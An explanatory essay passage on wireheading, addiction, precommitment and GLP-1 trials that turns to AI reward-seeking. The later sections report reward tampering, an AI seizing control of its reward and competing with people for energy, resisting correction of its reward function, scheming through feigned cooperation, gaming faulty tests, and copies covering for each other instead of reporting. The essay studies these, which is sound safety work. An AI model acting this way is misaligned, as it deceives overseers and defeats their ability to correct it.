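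The 2018 comparison concerns attachment to particular people. Respondents would lose touch with their family and friends whether or not they entered the machine, but inside it they would meet improved copies. Acceptance rose by 26 points, and Weijers infers that reality loses about half its value without those relationships. A hedonist would also predict a rise, since life without friends or family is less pleasant. Having fewer people to feel responsible for may also have made respondents more willing to enter. Still, 32% preferred to stay out even though they would lose touch with everyone close to them.

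*Valuing reality.* Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a new version of the Boris story, in which half of his best experiences had been real and he would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three said he should choose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This probably made little difference, because only one of the 73 wrote that it did not matter which life Boris chose.

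A more serious objection is what Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls the freebie problem. Boris loses nothing if respondents choose reality for him. Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

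All these results are consistent with people valuing both pleasure and reality. Suppose someone scores a life by its pleasure and adds 3 points if it is real. If both lives have 10 points of pleasure, the real one scores 13 and the machine one scores 10. If the machine offers 20 points of pleasure instead, it scores 20 and the real life still scores 13. So the 55% who chose the machine for Boris aren't necessarily hedonists, and people who refuse Nozick's offer may still care about pleasure.

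Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* used a different kind of experiment and also found that few people care only about what goes on in the mind. Participants made choices on behalf of people whose beliefs differed from the truth. Only 22% treated the person's welfare as depending on beliefs alone, while 42% treated it as independent of beliefs and 29% cared about both beliefs and the truth.

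De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals to psychological factors, now including risk aversion as well as status quo bias. He also points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. In Weijers's 2018 survey, respondents who were more interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in, as were those who had felt depressed in the past week. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so either link could be a coincidence.

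### Pleasure without a simulated life

Nozick's machine supplies a whole life, with projects, friends and setbacks. An electrode that acts only on the reward system supplies none of this, so a person could accept one and refuse the other.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, which is closer to wireheading with an electrode. People would take the pill every day for the rest of their lives, and it would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable without damaging their health. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Buscicchi argues that the two questions are not comparable, because people on the pill would still see the world as it is but would lose feelings that suit the situation, such as grief at a funeral.

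That difference makes the pill more informative than the machine for the study of wireheading. The pill produces pleasure whether or not anything good has happened, and about half the respondents said they would take it. This is evidence against the idea that people refuse pleasure simply because it is artificial. They may object more to losing everything else in their lives, which the pill seems to let them keep. Hindriks and Douven did not specify whether someone who enjoyed everything would still bother to go to work or call a friend.

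Kelly Inglis got a very different result in 2021, in what seems to have been the first such study at a Chinese university. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants agreed that this was a good future to aim for. But she asked about the fate of the world, which invites a moral judgement, whereas Hindriks and Douven asked people what they would do themselves. Her machine also replaced ordinary life entirely. The students' culture may have affected their answers too, but its effect can't be separated from that of the question.

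No published survey seems to have asked people directly whether they would accept brain stimulation for themselves purely for pleasure. A useful survey would ask some respondents about a device they could use for an hour in the evening and others about a device that never switches off. It would also vary whether they could still work and see their friends. Asking the same questions in several countries would show whether Inglis's result depends on the country she surveyed or the questions she asked.

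Even a well-designed survey would leave the choice hypothetical. Smith argues that people filling in a form cannot put themselves in the position of someone facing the real decision. Buscicchi replies that this detachment helps them judge more calmly what makes a life good. That is a fair defence of using the surveys in philosophy, but the same detachment makes them worse at predicting behaviour. Respondents have never felt electrical brain stimulation, unlike Heath's patient B-19, who protested when staff took his device away.

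### What a refusal can tell us about well-being

A hedonist can accept all these percentages and reply that they measure what people prefer, not what is good for them. Someone might refuse the machine because the thought of plugging in is distressing, and so miss a lifetime of pleasure, just as some people avoid the dentist even though going would spare them pain later. Weijers and Rowland got closer to the question of well-being by asking what is best for Boris, but people can be wrong about that too. Hedonists who give this reply also can't cite the 55% who chose the machine for Boris as support for their view.

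Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality, so refusing to enter the machine is no evidence against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his argument works only if pleasure alone ultimately motivates people, and that the refusals themselves give us reason to doubt this.

Predicting whether someone would wirehead depends on their preference, whichever side is right about well-being. Silverstein's account suggests why many people would not. A woman may have come to value her friends because she enjoyed their company, but she now wants the friends themselves. She judges the machine by that desire, so she might refuse to enter even though she would be perfectly content inside it.

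## How people avoid rewards they expect to trap them

People also refuse some rewards because they foresee what those rewards would make them want. A mother might believe that heroin would feel wonderful, but that after a few months she would want it more than she wanted to look after her children. She judges that future by what she cares about now and decides not to try the drug. Some AI models have also judged the future by their current values when reasoning about their own training.

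### Ulysses and the two selves

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The crew row past with wax in their ears. Ulysses is using *precommitment*, which means restricting one's own later options to resist an expected temptation.

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the model of imperfect rationality in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A perfectly rational person would not need the ropes, but Ulysses was rational enough to plan around his weakness. Under Elster's narrow definition, a person binds himself only by setting up some cause in the outside world, and doing so must be easier than resisting the temptation later. A gambler who signs a casino's ban meets this definition, but someone who foresees the same trouble and simply never enters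 a casino does not.

The economist Thomas Schelling described self-control as a contest between two selves who take turns in charge. One of his examples was a cocaine clinic in Denver, where patients could deposit a letter confessing their drug use. The clinic would mail the letter if a test detected cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to his licensing board.

Schelling also asked whether other people should obey a person's earlier or later wishes when the two conflict. A woman may ask her doctor before labour to withhold the anaesthetic, then demand it during labour. Similarly, the patient with the pain implant begged for limits on her stimulator and then wanted it back. Ulysses's crew had an easier choice because obeying his later orders would have killed him.

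### Why preferences reverse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that this conflict arises from the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. In a simple version of his formula:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a woman can have 4 units of something now or 7 units in two days. The smaller reward is worth 4 to her and the larger one 7/3, or 2.33, so she takes the smaller. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the larger is worth 7/13, or 0.54, so she prefers to wait for the larger. Her preference switches when the smaller reward is about 40 hours away.

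A constant discount factor, like the γ in the formula for the reward prediction error, never produces this reversal. If each day of delay multiplies value by 0.9, the larger reward is worth 5.67 now and the smaller one is worth 4. Ten more days of delay shrink both values by the same proportion, so the larger reward is still preferred.

Ten days ahead, the woman can expect to end up with 4 if she does nothing, or 7 if she can lock in the later reward. At that point she would value a locked-in reward of 4.73 as much as the 4 she would otherwise take, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2.27 of the 7 for a device that locks it in. In the last 40 hours, she would not want the device even if she had to give up nothing for it.

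Ainslie tested precommitment with ten pigeons in 1974. They could peck a key for a little food at once or hold off for a few seconds and get more, and most of them nearly always pecked. He then added a second key that they could peck beforehand to stop the immediate option from appearing. Three of the ten learned to peck the second key consistently, and they ignored it when it didn't remove the immediate option. So an animal can precommit without language or an explicit theory of its own weakness, though most of the pigeons never learned to.

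People can also bind themselves without any device, by treating today's choice as a precedent. If the woman expects to face the same choice every day for 30 days and makes all 30 choices together, always waiting is worth 17.9 to her and always giving in is worth 16.0. But if she can persuade herself that today is an exception, giving in is worth 4 and waiting is worth only 2.33.

Ainslie's formula holds the rewards fixed, but an addictive drug may also change what its user values. The mother in the first example would then have a reason to refuse heroin even if her discounting never reversed her preferences.

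### Who signs up for a commitment device

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Those who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed and forfeited it to charity if they failed. Only 11% of smokers offered the account signed up, but the full group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it led to about 27 additional passes for every 100 of them.

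That estimate may not hold for the 89% who declined. In a 2015 trial, Scott Halpern and colleagues offered programmes for quitting smoking to employees of an American pharmacy chain and their friends and relatives. About 90% of smokers accepted a programme that paid them to quit, but only 14% accepted one that required a $150 deposit of their own. As a result, only 10% of all smokers offered a deposit programme quit, compared with 16% of those offered rewards alone. Among smokers who would have accepted either kind, however, the researchers estimated that the quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards.

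Demand was higher in a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, reported in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019). Most drivers were willing to give up substantial payments for incentives to stay sober. Ainslie's account predicts this, although some drivers may have chosen the incentives to impress the researchers. The incentives reduced daytime drinking but left overall drinking unchanged, which suggests the men drank later in the day. They did not clearly work or earn more, but sobriety raised their savings by 50%.

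For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some participants a phone function that let them limit their daily time on each app. Users usually could not override a limit immediately (Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026). About 78% set limits tight enough to matter, and use of the main apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting a limit costs nothing, which probably explains much of why uptake was higher than for the smokers' deposits.

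The same experiment tested how well people foresee a habit. The researchers told some participants three weeks in advance that they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Anyone who expected that using social media now would make them want it more later should have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the later reduction easier. Allcott and colleagues conclude from this and other evidence that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. People who don't foresee a habit have no reason to buy a device to prevent it. The researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

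Several theories predict a demand for commitment devices, including Ainslie's account of discounting and the idea that two selves compete within a person. Giné and colleagues point out that all these theories require people to have some insight into their own behaviour. Uptake is therefore evidence of foresight, but it does not show which theory is right.

### Casino bans and disulfiram

Many casinos let gamblers ban themselves, but few gamblers do. Robert Williams and colleagues estimated that between 0.6% and 7% of problem gamblers in Canada had done so. Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had banned themselves from casinos in Missouri. Most had reduced their gambling, yet half of those who tried to get back into a casino succeeded. The researchers therefore credited the decision to enrol more than enforcement. The study had no comparison group,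 and people who sign up when their gambling is at its worst might have improved anyway.

Some people take disulfiram to commit themselves in advance to not drinking. The drug stops the body from fully breaking down alcohol, so drinking causes flushing, nausea and a pounding heart, even days after the last pill. But the patient has to keep taking it. In a trial published in 1986, Richard Fuller and colleagues randomly assigned 605 men to a full dose, a dose too small to work, or a vitamin. Only about a fifth took their pills as directed, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many men stayed abstinent for a year. Among the men who did drink and completed all their interviews, those on the full dose drank on 49 days, compared with 75 and 87 in the other groups.

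A 2014 meta-analysis by Marilyn Skinner and colleagues found that disulfiram helped when patients knew what they were taking, but not in blinded trials. This fits the idea that the drug works by threat, because patients on a placebo who think it might be disulfiram also have a reason not to drink. But unblinded trials are more open to bias, so they may overstate the benefit.

### People who never start

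Most people who avoid addiction to heroin or cocaine do so by never taking the drug. Some foresaw what it might do to them. Others never had the chance, could not afford it or were not interested, so a count of non-users does not measure how many people abstained because they foresaw harm.

The decline in cocaine use among American teenagers is some of the best evidence that beliefs about a drug's risks affect whether people use it. In Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of school students, the share of final-year students who saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice rose from 34% in 1986 to 48% in 1987, after the basketball player Len Bias died of an overdose. The share who had used cocaine in the past year fell from about 13% in 1986 to 3% in 1992. More students in 1989 than in 1986 said cocaine was easy to get, so a shortage does not explain how the decline began.

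Beliefs about a drug's risk and use of the drug do not always change together, though. The share of students who saw great risk in regular marijuana use halved between 2006 and 2017, while use in the past year rose only from about 32% to 37%. The survey's question about "risk" also covers both physical harm, such as an overdose or heart attack, and coming to want cocaine above everything else, so the answers cannot show how many students were avoiding each.

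Jerald Bachman and colleagues found that disapproval of cocaine rose along with its perceived risk. But people who disapprove of drugs also choose friends who agree with them, which makes it hard to tell how much friends influence drug use. Greg Duncan and colleagues avoided this problem by studying university students who had been randomly assigned roommates. Men who had binge-drunk before university drank much more if their roommate had too. The effect was largest for these men, and the researchers found none for women or for marijuana use.

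Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues pooled 112 studies and found that a 10% rise in the price of alcohol was associated with about 5% less drinking overall, but only about 3% less heavy drinking.

The clearest evidence about the effect of access comes from people who did not choose it. Michael Barnett and colleagues compared older Americans who happened to see different doctors in the same emergency department. Some doctors prescribed opioids to 24% of these patients and others to 7%. Over the next year, 1.5% of the patients who saw the high prescribers became long-term opioid users, compared with 1.2% of those who saw the low prescribers. The patients' foresight is unlikely to explain this difference, though long-term use is not the same as addiction.

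Heroin use among US soldiers in Vietnam suggests that opportunity can matter far more than foresight. War changed much besides access to the drug, but many of the veterans in Robins's study who first used heroin there had probably never been offered it at home. To measure foresight, researchers would need to find people who were offered a drug, could afford it and expected to enjoy it, and ask why they refused.

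### Drugs that weaken a craving

Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink, but it doesn't reduce their desire to drink. A drug that weakened the desire would make this deterrent unnecessary. In Ainslie's example, halving the appeal of the smaller reward would reduce its present value to 2, below the larger reward's 2.33, so the woman would wait for the larger one without having to restrain herself in advance.

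GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide may work this way. They imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Someone who takes one to drink less is choosing to change what they will want, though they can reverse the choice by skipping the next doses. Other people report drinking less without having set out to. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the drug was the reason.

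Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, provide much stronger evidence. They recruited 108 people in Denmark who had obesity and wanted treatment for their drinking, 19 of whom had already tried disulfiram. For 26 weeks, half received semaglutide and half a placebo, and everyone could have therapy. Patients wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections so that the click of the semaglutide pen would not reveal who was getting the drug.

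At the start, patients drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with placebo. After adjusting for how much patients drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Craving also fell more with semaglutide.

The blinding was imperfect, because 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7% of the placebo group. Patients who guessed they were on semaglutide might have underreported their drinking. But a blood marker of alcohol use fell in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group, so the benefit was not limited to self-reports. Fourteen people dropped out of the placebo group, five because they had obtained a semaglutide prescription, and six dropped out of the semaglutide group.

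A drug that weakens one desire might weaken others. Patients taking semaglutide reported slightly more improvement in psychological health than those taking a placebo, but their overall quality of life was no better. The questionnaires showed no sign of general apathy, though they were not designed to measure it.

Other alcohol trials have mostly had similar results. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low-dose semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people who were not seeking treatment. The drug reduced craving and some measures of drinking. Fierce Biotech reports a 24-week trial of pemvidutide, which acts on the GLP-1 receptor and one other hormone receptor. Patients on the drug had 4.2 fewer heavy drinking days a week, compared with 2.75 fewer for those on placebo. Five patients stopped taking pemvidutide because of side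 effects, and none stopped taking the placebo.

Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) summarises an eight-week trial of semaglutide pills with 50 people. The main test was how much participants craved their favourite drink after holding and smelling it for three minutes, and the pills made no significant difference. But those taking them drank less on the days they drank and reported fewer cravings in daily life. The researchers think the test's single question may be a poor measure of craving, and warn that the results may not apply to people who drink for relief.

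*Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes a trial of 127 patients in which exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, did not reduce heavy drinking days. An exploratory analysis suggested a benefit in patients with obesity, so Klausen and colleagues recruited only such patients for their semaglutide trial. Nobody yet knows how well semaglutide works for heavy drinkers of normal weight. Larger trials are under way, including two of Eli Lilly's brenipatide with a planned 1,100 patients each.

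Trials in smokers have had conflicting results. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1RAs) as treatment for nicotine cessation* describes a six-week trial with 84 smokers in which exenatide raised the abstinence rate by 19.5 percentage points and weakened the urge to smoke. In a larger trial, with 255 smokers, 32% were abstinent after a year whether or not they had received dulaglutide. Everyone in that trial also received varenicline, an effective medicine for quitting, which may have left little room for dulaglutide to improve the results.

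Freethink's *Weight-loss drug reduces cravings for opioids in small study* (2024) reports a three-week trial of liraglutide, another GLP-1 drug, with 20 patients in residential treatment. Those who received it were more likely to report no opioid cravings, but the trial was too short to show whether they would stay off opioids after going home. The evidence for cocaine comes mainly from animals. *Addiction as a cardiometabolic disease* cites experiments in which GLP-1 drugs reduced animals' cocaine-seeking and the dopamine release that cocaine causes. The paper found no large randomized trials in people.

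## Arguments from human addiction to AI that seeks its own reward

Researchers disagree about whether a capable AI would judge its own reward by its present values, as the mother does when she turns down heroin. Several of their arguments start from the fact that people mostly decline to wirehead.

### The case for expecting it

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave four idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite everything an agent observes of the world. Each agent programs its own box. One agent maximises reward, one pursues a goal defined by what it observes, one tries to predict its observations, and one, the knowledge-seeker, tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. All except the knowledge-seeker end up relying on the box. The reward-maximiser programs it to always show the maximum reward of 1, and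 the predictor programs it to show a sequence so simple that it never guesses wrong. The knowledge-seeker goes back to the real world because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

The reward-maximiser must first be confident enough that the box exists. If p is the probability it gives to this and r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, it starts using the box no later than when

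p > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 67% if the average honest reward is 0.5, and 91% if it is 0.9. An agent that gets more reward honestly needs stronger evidence, but enough evidence will convince it as long as its honest reward is below the maximum.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user, but unlike the drug user, it has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the world clearly and reason about it. They also argue that if the world can rewrite the agent's code, in a simplified case the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Such an agent would behave very differently from Niven's current addict.

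Everitt and colleagues studied when tampering would help an agent collect reward. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds, but the program rewards rocks by mistake, and the user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on either of two squares, each of which switches the reward for one kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. The researchers can use their diagrams to prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper, but not that it has one, so they conclude only that a standard agent "may" have such an incentive.

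Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would discover how to tamper with its reward through ordinary scientific reasoning. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* outlines their example. A magic box displays a number that measures how good the world is, and a camera passes the number to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Once it learns that the reward follows the camera, it will try to keep the camera reading 1 for ever. More energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.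 The argument concerns agents that plan far ahead, and it assumes that the test takes little effort and that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the first hypothesis.

These arguments show what an agent would do if it already chose whatever it expected to bring the most reward, but not whether training produces such an agent.

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner thinks that training an AI with reward usually doesn't make it seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which need not include any thought about reward. If a woman enjoys eating pizza with her friends, her brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". It would strengthen a desire for reward itself only if she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Similarly,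 an AI that earns reward for putting trash in a bin has probably been attending to trash. If it later learns that a button delivers the reward, its training has given it no reason to press the button. It may also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer puts trash away.

One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that pursue it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

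Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly. Turner points out that such an algorithm could turn anyone into a drug addict. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back through every step of the journey until the learner set off. Real learners don't explore like this, because anything that tried every action would soon die.

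Turner explains people's refusals in the same way. He says they have learned to care about things such as dogs, so they don't want to become someone who cares only about a drug. He accepts that people also value reward somewhat, since most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He expects trained AI to have a similar, secondary interest in reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, without a built-in planner. Developers often use such methods to train language models.

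### One drug and three ways of deciding

Suppose a parent gets a reward of 10 a day from family life. A drug would give her 100 a day but end her family life.

If she maximises predicted reward, she takes the drug, even if it will kill her in five years and she would otherwise live for forty. Five years at 100 a day give a total reward of 182,500, while forty years at 10 a day give only 146,000.

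If she judges the future by her present goals, she refuses. She correctly predicts the reward of 100, but she cares about her family, and the drug would leave her without one. Tomasik (2014) suggests that the difference depends on whether an agent evaluates a change by the values it has before the change or after it. He uses this to explain why people would turn down Nozick's machine. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, by Bill Hibbard, recommends building AI that evaluates futures by its present values, but notes that such an agent needs an accurate model of the world.

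If she tries the drug once, the experience may retrain her. Suppose her brain first values the drug at 0 and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error with each dose. One dose raises the drug's value to 10, the same as family life, and a second raises it to 19. If these values guide her choices, judging the future by her present goals no longer protects her. This arithmetic exaggerates the danger of a single dose, since most people who try a drug never become dependent on it.

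Everitt and colleagues show that agents that judge by present goals can differ in whether they foresee that a change to their reward function will change what they do later. On the grid, an agent that foresees this avoids the user, keeps its mistaken reward function and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function will always guide it makes no effort to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds. A parent with this foresight would refuse even one dose, while a parent without it would see no harm in a dose beyond a lost afternoon. The foresight that protects people from addiction could therefore make an AI resist correction.

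### Wireheading without a desire for reward

The AI researcher Leo Gao agrees with Turner that a trained system need not have reward as its goal, but he thinks it could wirehead anyway. The reward is stored in a computer's memory, and a system might come to care about having a large number in that location without ever thinking of it as reward. Training would favour this system because it scores well. Gao thinks people avoid wireheading partly because the brain's reward circuitry is fairly simple. It can't respond to an electrode until the current is on, whereas the rest of the brain can anticipate the danger and avoid it. An AI system might find it harder to get around a more powerful training algorithm.

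However, most training methods can strengthen only behavior that a system has tried, and it may never try tampering, just as the girl may never think of touching the star chart. Gao's argument therefore depends on how easily a system can discover tampering by chance or work out how to do it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, considers agents with a built-in planner, which Turner's 2023 note excludes. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward, all else being equal) from a strong one (wanting only reward). He expects brain-like AI to have a weak drive by default, but probably not a strong one.

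His reason is that the brain gives credit for a reward to whatever the learner was thinking about at the time. This is sometimes the reward itself, but more often food or a friend. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. When she later learns that this reward consists of signals in her brain, she doesn't start to want the signals, because candy already predicts the reward and there is no prediction error to learn from. Panlilio's rats showed the same blocking effect with cocaine cues.

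A weak drive for reward can still outweigh other values if the reward is large enough. Suppose the parent values family life, but also values any reward she receives at 5% of its size. A day with her family is worth 10.5 to her and a day on the drug is worth 5, so she refuses the drug. If the drug gave her a reward of 1,000 a day, it would be worth 50 and she would take it. A brain probably can't produce unlimited reward, but a program may be able to set its reward to the largest number its memory can hold. Byrnes also warns that an AI with a wireheading drive might expect people to stop it, and so try to gain control over them first.

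Byrnes has since become more worried about a related problem. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that almost all the reward functions researchers describe would eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm. These functions score only what is visible from outside, so an AI can avoid a penalty for lying by not getting caught.

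Other critics argue that better planners will track reward more closely. The writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in which a simple training method produces a system that does so. A network chooses between two levers, and at first only the left one gives reward. If the network has no memory, it learns to choose left and keeps doing so after the experimenter switches which lever gives reward. A network that can see its past rewards, and has trained through many such switches, changes levers after perhaps five failures without any further training. This network adjusts its behaviour to get reward, even though the training method that produced it contains no planner.

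Seth Herd, who has studied decision-making in the brain, thinks people also pursue reward, but do it badly. In his view, they imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how good each would feel. They would turn down a machine that offered years of pleasure because the thought of abandoning their family outweighs it. A better planner would add up the rewards more accurately and choose the machine.

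Branwen's example is good evidence that training without a built-in planner can produce a system that responds flexibly to reward. But the network uses reward as a clue to which lever gives more reward, and nothing in the example suggests it would take control of how reward is given if it could. Herd's account assumes that people are trying to add up future rewards, which Turner denies.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

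People have many innate drives, whereas training usually gives an AI a single score. Cohen uses this difference to argue against Turner, saying that people refuse drugs because evolution directly gave them other desires, such as sexual attraction, which often appears before any sexual experience could have rewarded it. If so, people's refusals are weak evidence about a system that learns only from reward. But a language model also learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this would affect his argument. The score may also combine several measures, such as whether code passes its tests and how highly another model rates it.

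Byrnes also points out that some human drives, unlike most AI rewards, respond to what the individual is thinking. For example, a person can feel guilty about a plan that nobody else will ever discover.

Evolution has also given people some protection. Tomasik notes that without boredom and diminishing returns, an animal might exploit one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. If a drug were common for long enough, evolution would favour animals that found it less rewarding. An AI has such protection only if its designers supply it, though they can fix a fault between one model and the next, far faster than evolution could. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because boredom did not stop Olds's rats from pressing a lever to stimulate the hypothalamus, and it can't explain why someone refuses a drug they have never tried.

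Another difference is that an adult can decide never to try heroin, but an AI doesn't choose its training tasks. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it understands what pressing it would do, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. That is difficult if the grader makes mistakes, because the AI may earn reward for exploiting them long before anyone notices. Byrnes similarly says he has avoided nicotine, but an AI in training will certainly encounter many faulty grades. In this respect, the AI is more like the patients in Barnett's study, whose exposure to opioids depended on which emergency doctor they saw, than like the mother who refuses heroin.

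People also never stop learning, so a drug can change what they want at any age. Many AI models, however, keep the same internal settings after release. Such a model can't become addicted through one experience while it is in use, and it may have no reward signal to take control of. But fixed settings protect only against new habits. A model that learned to seek reward in training could go on acting as if a grader were watching. Some developers may also continue training models on the work those models do for users, which would change those settings.

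The most important difference may be that training can reward an AI for modelling its grader. People, by contrast, did well for thousands of years without knowing that they had dopamine neurons. Suppose an AI trains on 100 coding problems, five of which have faulty tests that reject the correct answer. A model that always tries to solve the problem scores 95, while one that works out what the tests will accept can score 100. Turner's point about red objects doesn't apply here, because solving the problem doesn't always earn the reward, and training favours the model that models the grader. Cohen adds that some tasks can't be done well without working out what is rewarded. An agent that has to master an unfamiliar video game in 50 attempts must work out what earns points and then do it.

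Even so, this doesn't prove that the AI will want reward for its own sake. It could learn a separate trick for each kind of faulty test, or learn to study the grader only when it is coding. More varied tasks should push it harder towards a general interest in reward, because a single habit of working out what the grader rewards would then replace many tricks.

### A wider category: fitness-seekers

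Alex Mallen argues that researchers have paid too much attention to reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), he starts from the idea that training preserves motives that cause their own preservation. Wanting reward is one such motive, and there are others close to it. Mallen calls an AI with any of these motives a *fitness-seeker*, by analogy with evolutionary fitness.

A reward-seeker in his sense wants a high score on the current task, including every action that shares the score. Another kind of fitness-seeker cares only about the score that training assigns to its present action. The two behave alike if the only score comes at the end of the task. Otherwise, the second might be safer, because seizing power with one action is nearly impossible. An *influence-seeker* wants its own motives to keep shaping the AI's behaviour after release, and will give up reward for this.

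Mallen contrasts all of these with *schemers*, which try to survive training so they can pursue a long-term goal. A schemer resembles the parent who refuses the drug to protect what she cares about. Mallen thinks training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer also has to reason about when good behaviour serves its hidden goal. If it never needs that reasoning in training, the reasoning may gradually disappear.

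These distinctions matter for safety because a test that catches one kind of AI may miss another. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside a sealed environment. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards, because it cares only about the current task. An influence-seeker should decline the offer. Developers who keep discarding the models that fail could therefore end up with one that is harder to detect. The test also works only if the AI believes the offer, and training it to pass may teach it to disbelieve such offers.

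A reward-seeker monitoring another copy of itself will probably report misbehaviour, because it gains nothing by protecting the copy. But an influence-seeker might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

### What each view predicts

The theories differ most clearly about an AI that gets a new and easy way to control its own reward.

| View | What the AI does | What makes tampering more likely |
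|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | Tests whether it can control the reward, then takes control and defends it | Longer planning and more ways to act |
| Turner | Usually leaves the reward alone | Earlier training that rewarded thoughts about reward |
| Gao | Tampers if training has favoured a policy that does so | A stronger training algorithm and an easier exploit |
| Byrnes | Tampers if its other goals lose little | A larger reward or a lower cost to those goals |
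| Mallen | Tampers if it is a reward-seeker; declines if it is an influence-seeker | Training that favours reward-seeking over other motives |

Some results would fit nearly all of these views. Even Turner would expect a model that has earned reward for tampering to tamper again, because the reward strengthened the behaviour. A refusal to tamper is also ambiguous, since the model's goal could be to do its task well or to avoid being retrained.

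A better test would use a model that understands how its reward works but has never earned reward for tampering. Researchers would give it a chance to tamper unlike any in its training, and vary how much of the task it had to give up to do so. If Turner is right, the model will usually finish the task. If it tampered even when that meant giving up most of the task, that would be strong evidence against him. Researchers could also change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same, which would show whether it was responding to the grader or had only learned a habit.

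## Experiments on reward-seeking and reward tampering in AI systems

Researchers can usually tell from the logs whether an AI system has tampered with its reward. It is harder to tell whether the system was seeking the reward or whether training had only strengthened an action that happened to be rewarded.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

In 2018 Vahid Behzadan and colleagues worked out when a program learning to play the video game Snake would develop an "addictive" preference for a drug-like reward. In most such experiments, exploiting the reward earns more than doing the task, so they mainly test whether the agent will discover the exploit. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a case where abandoning the task earns less than doing it.

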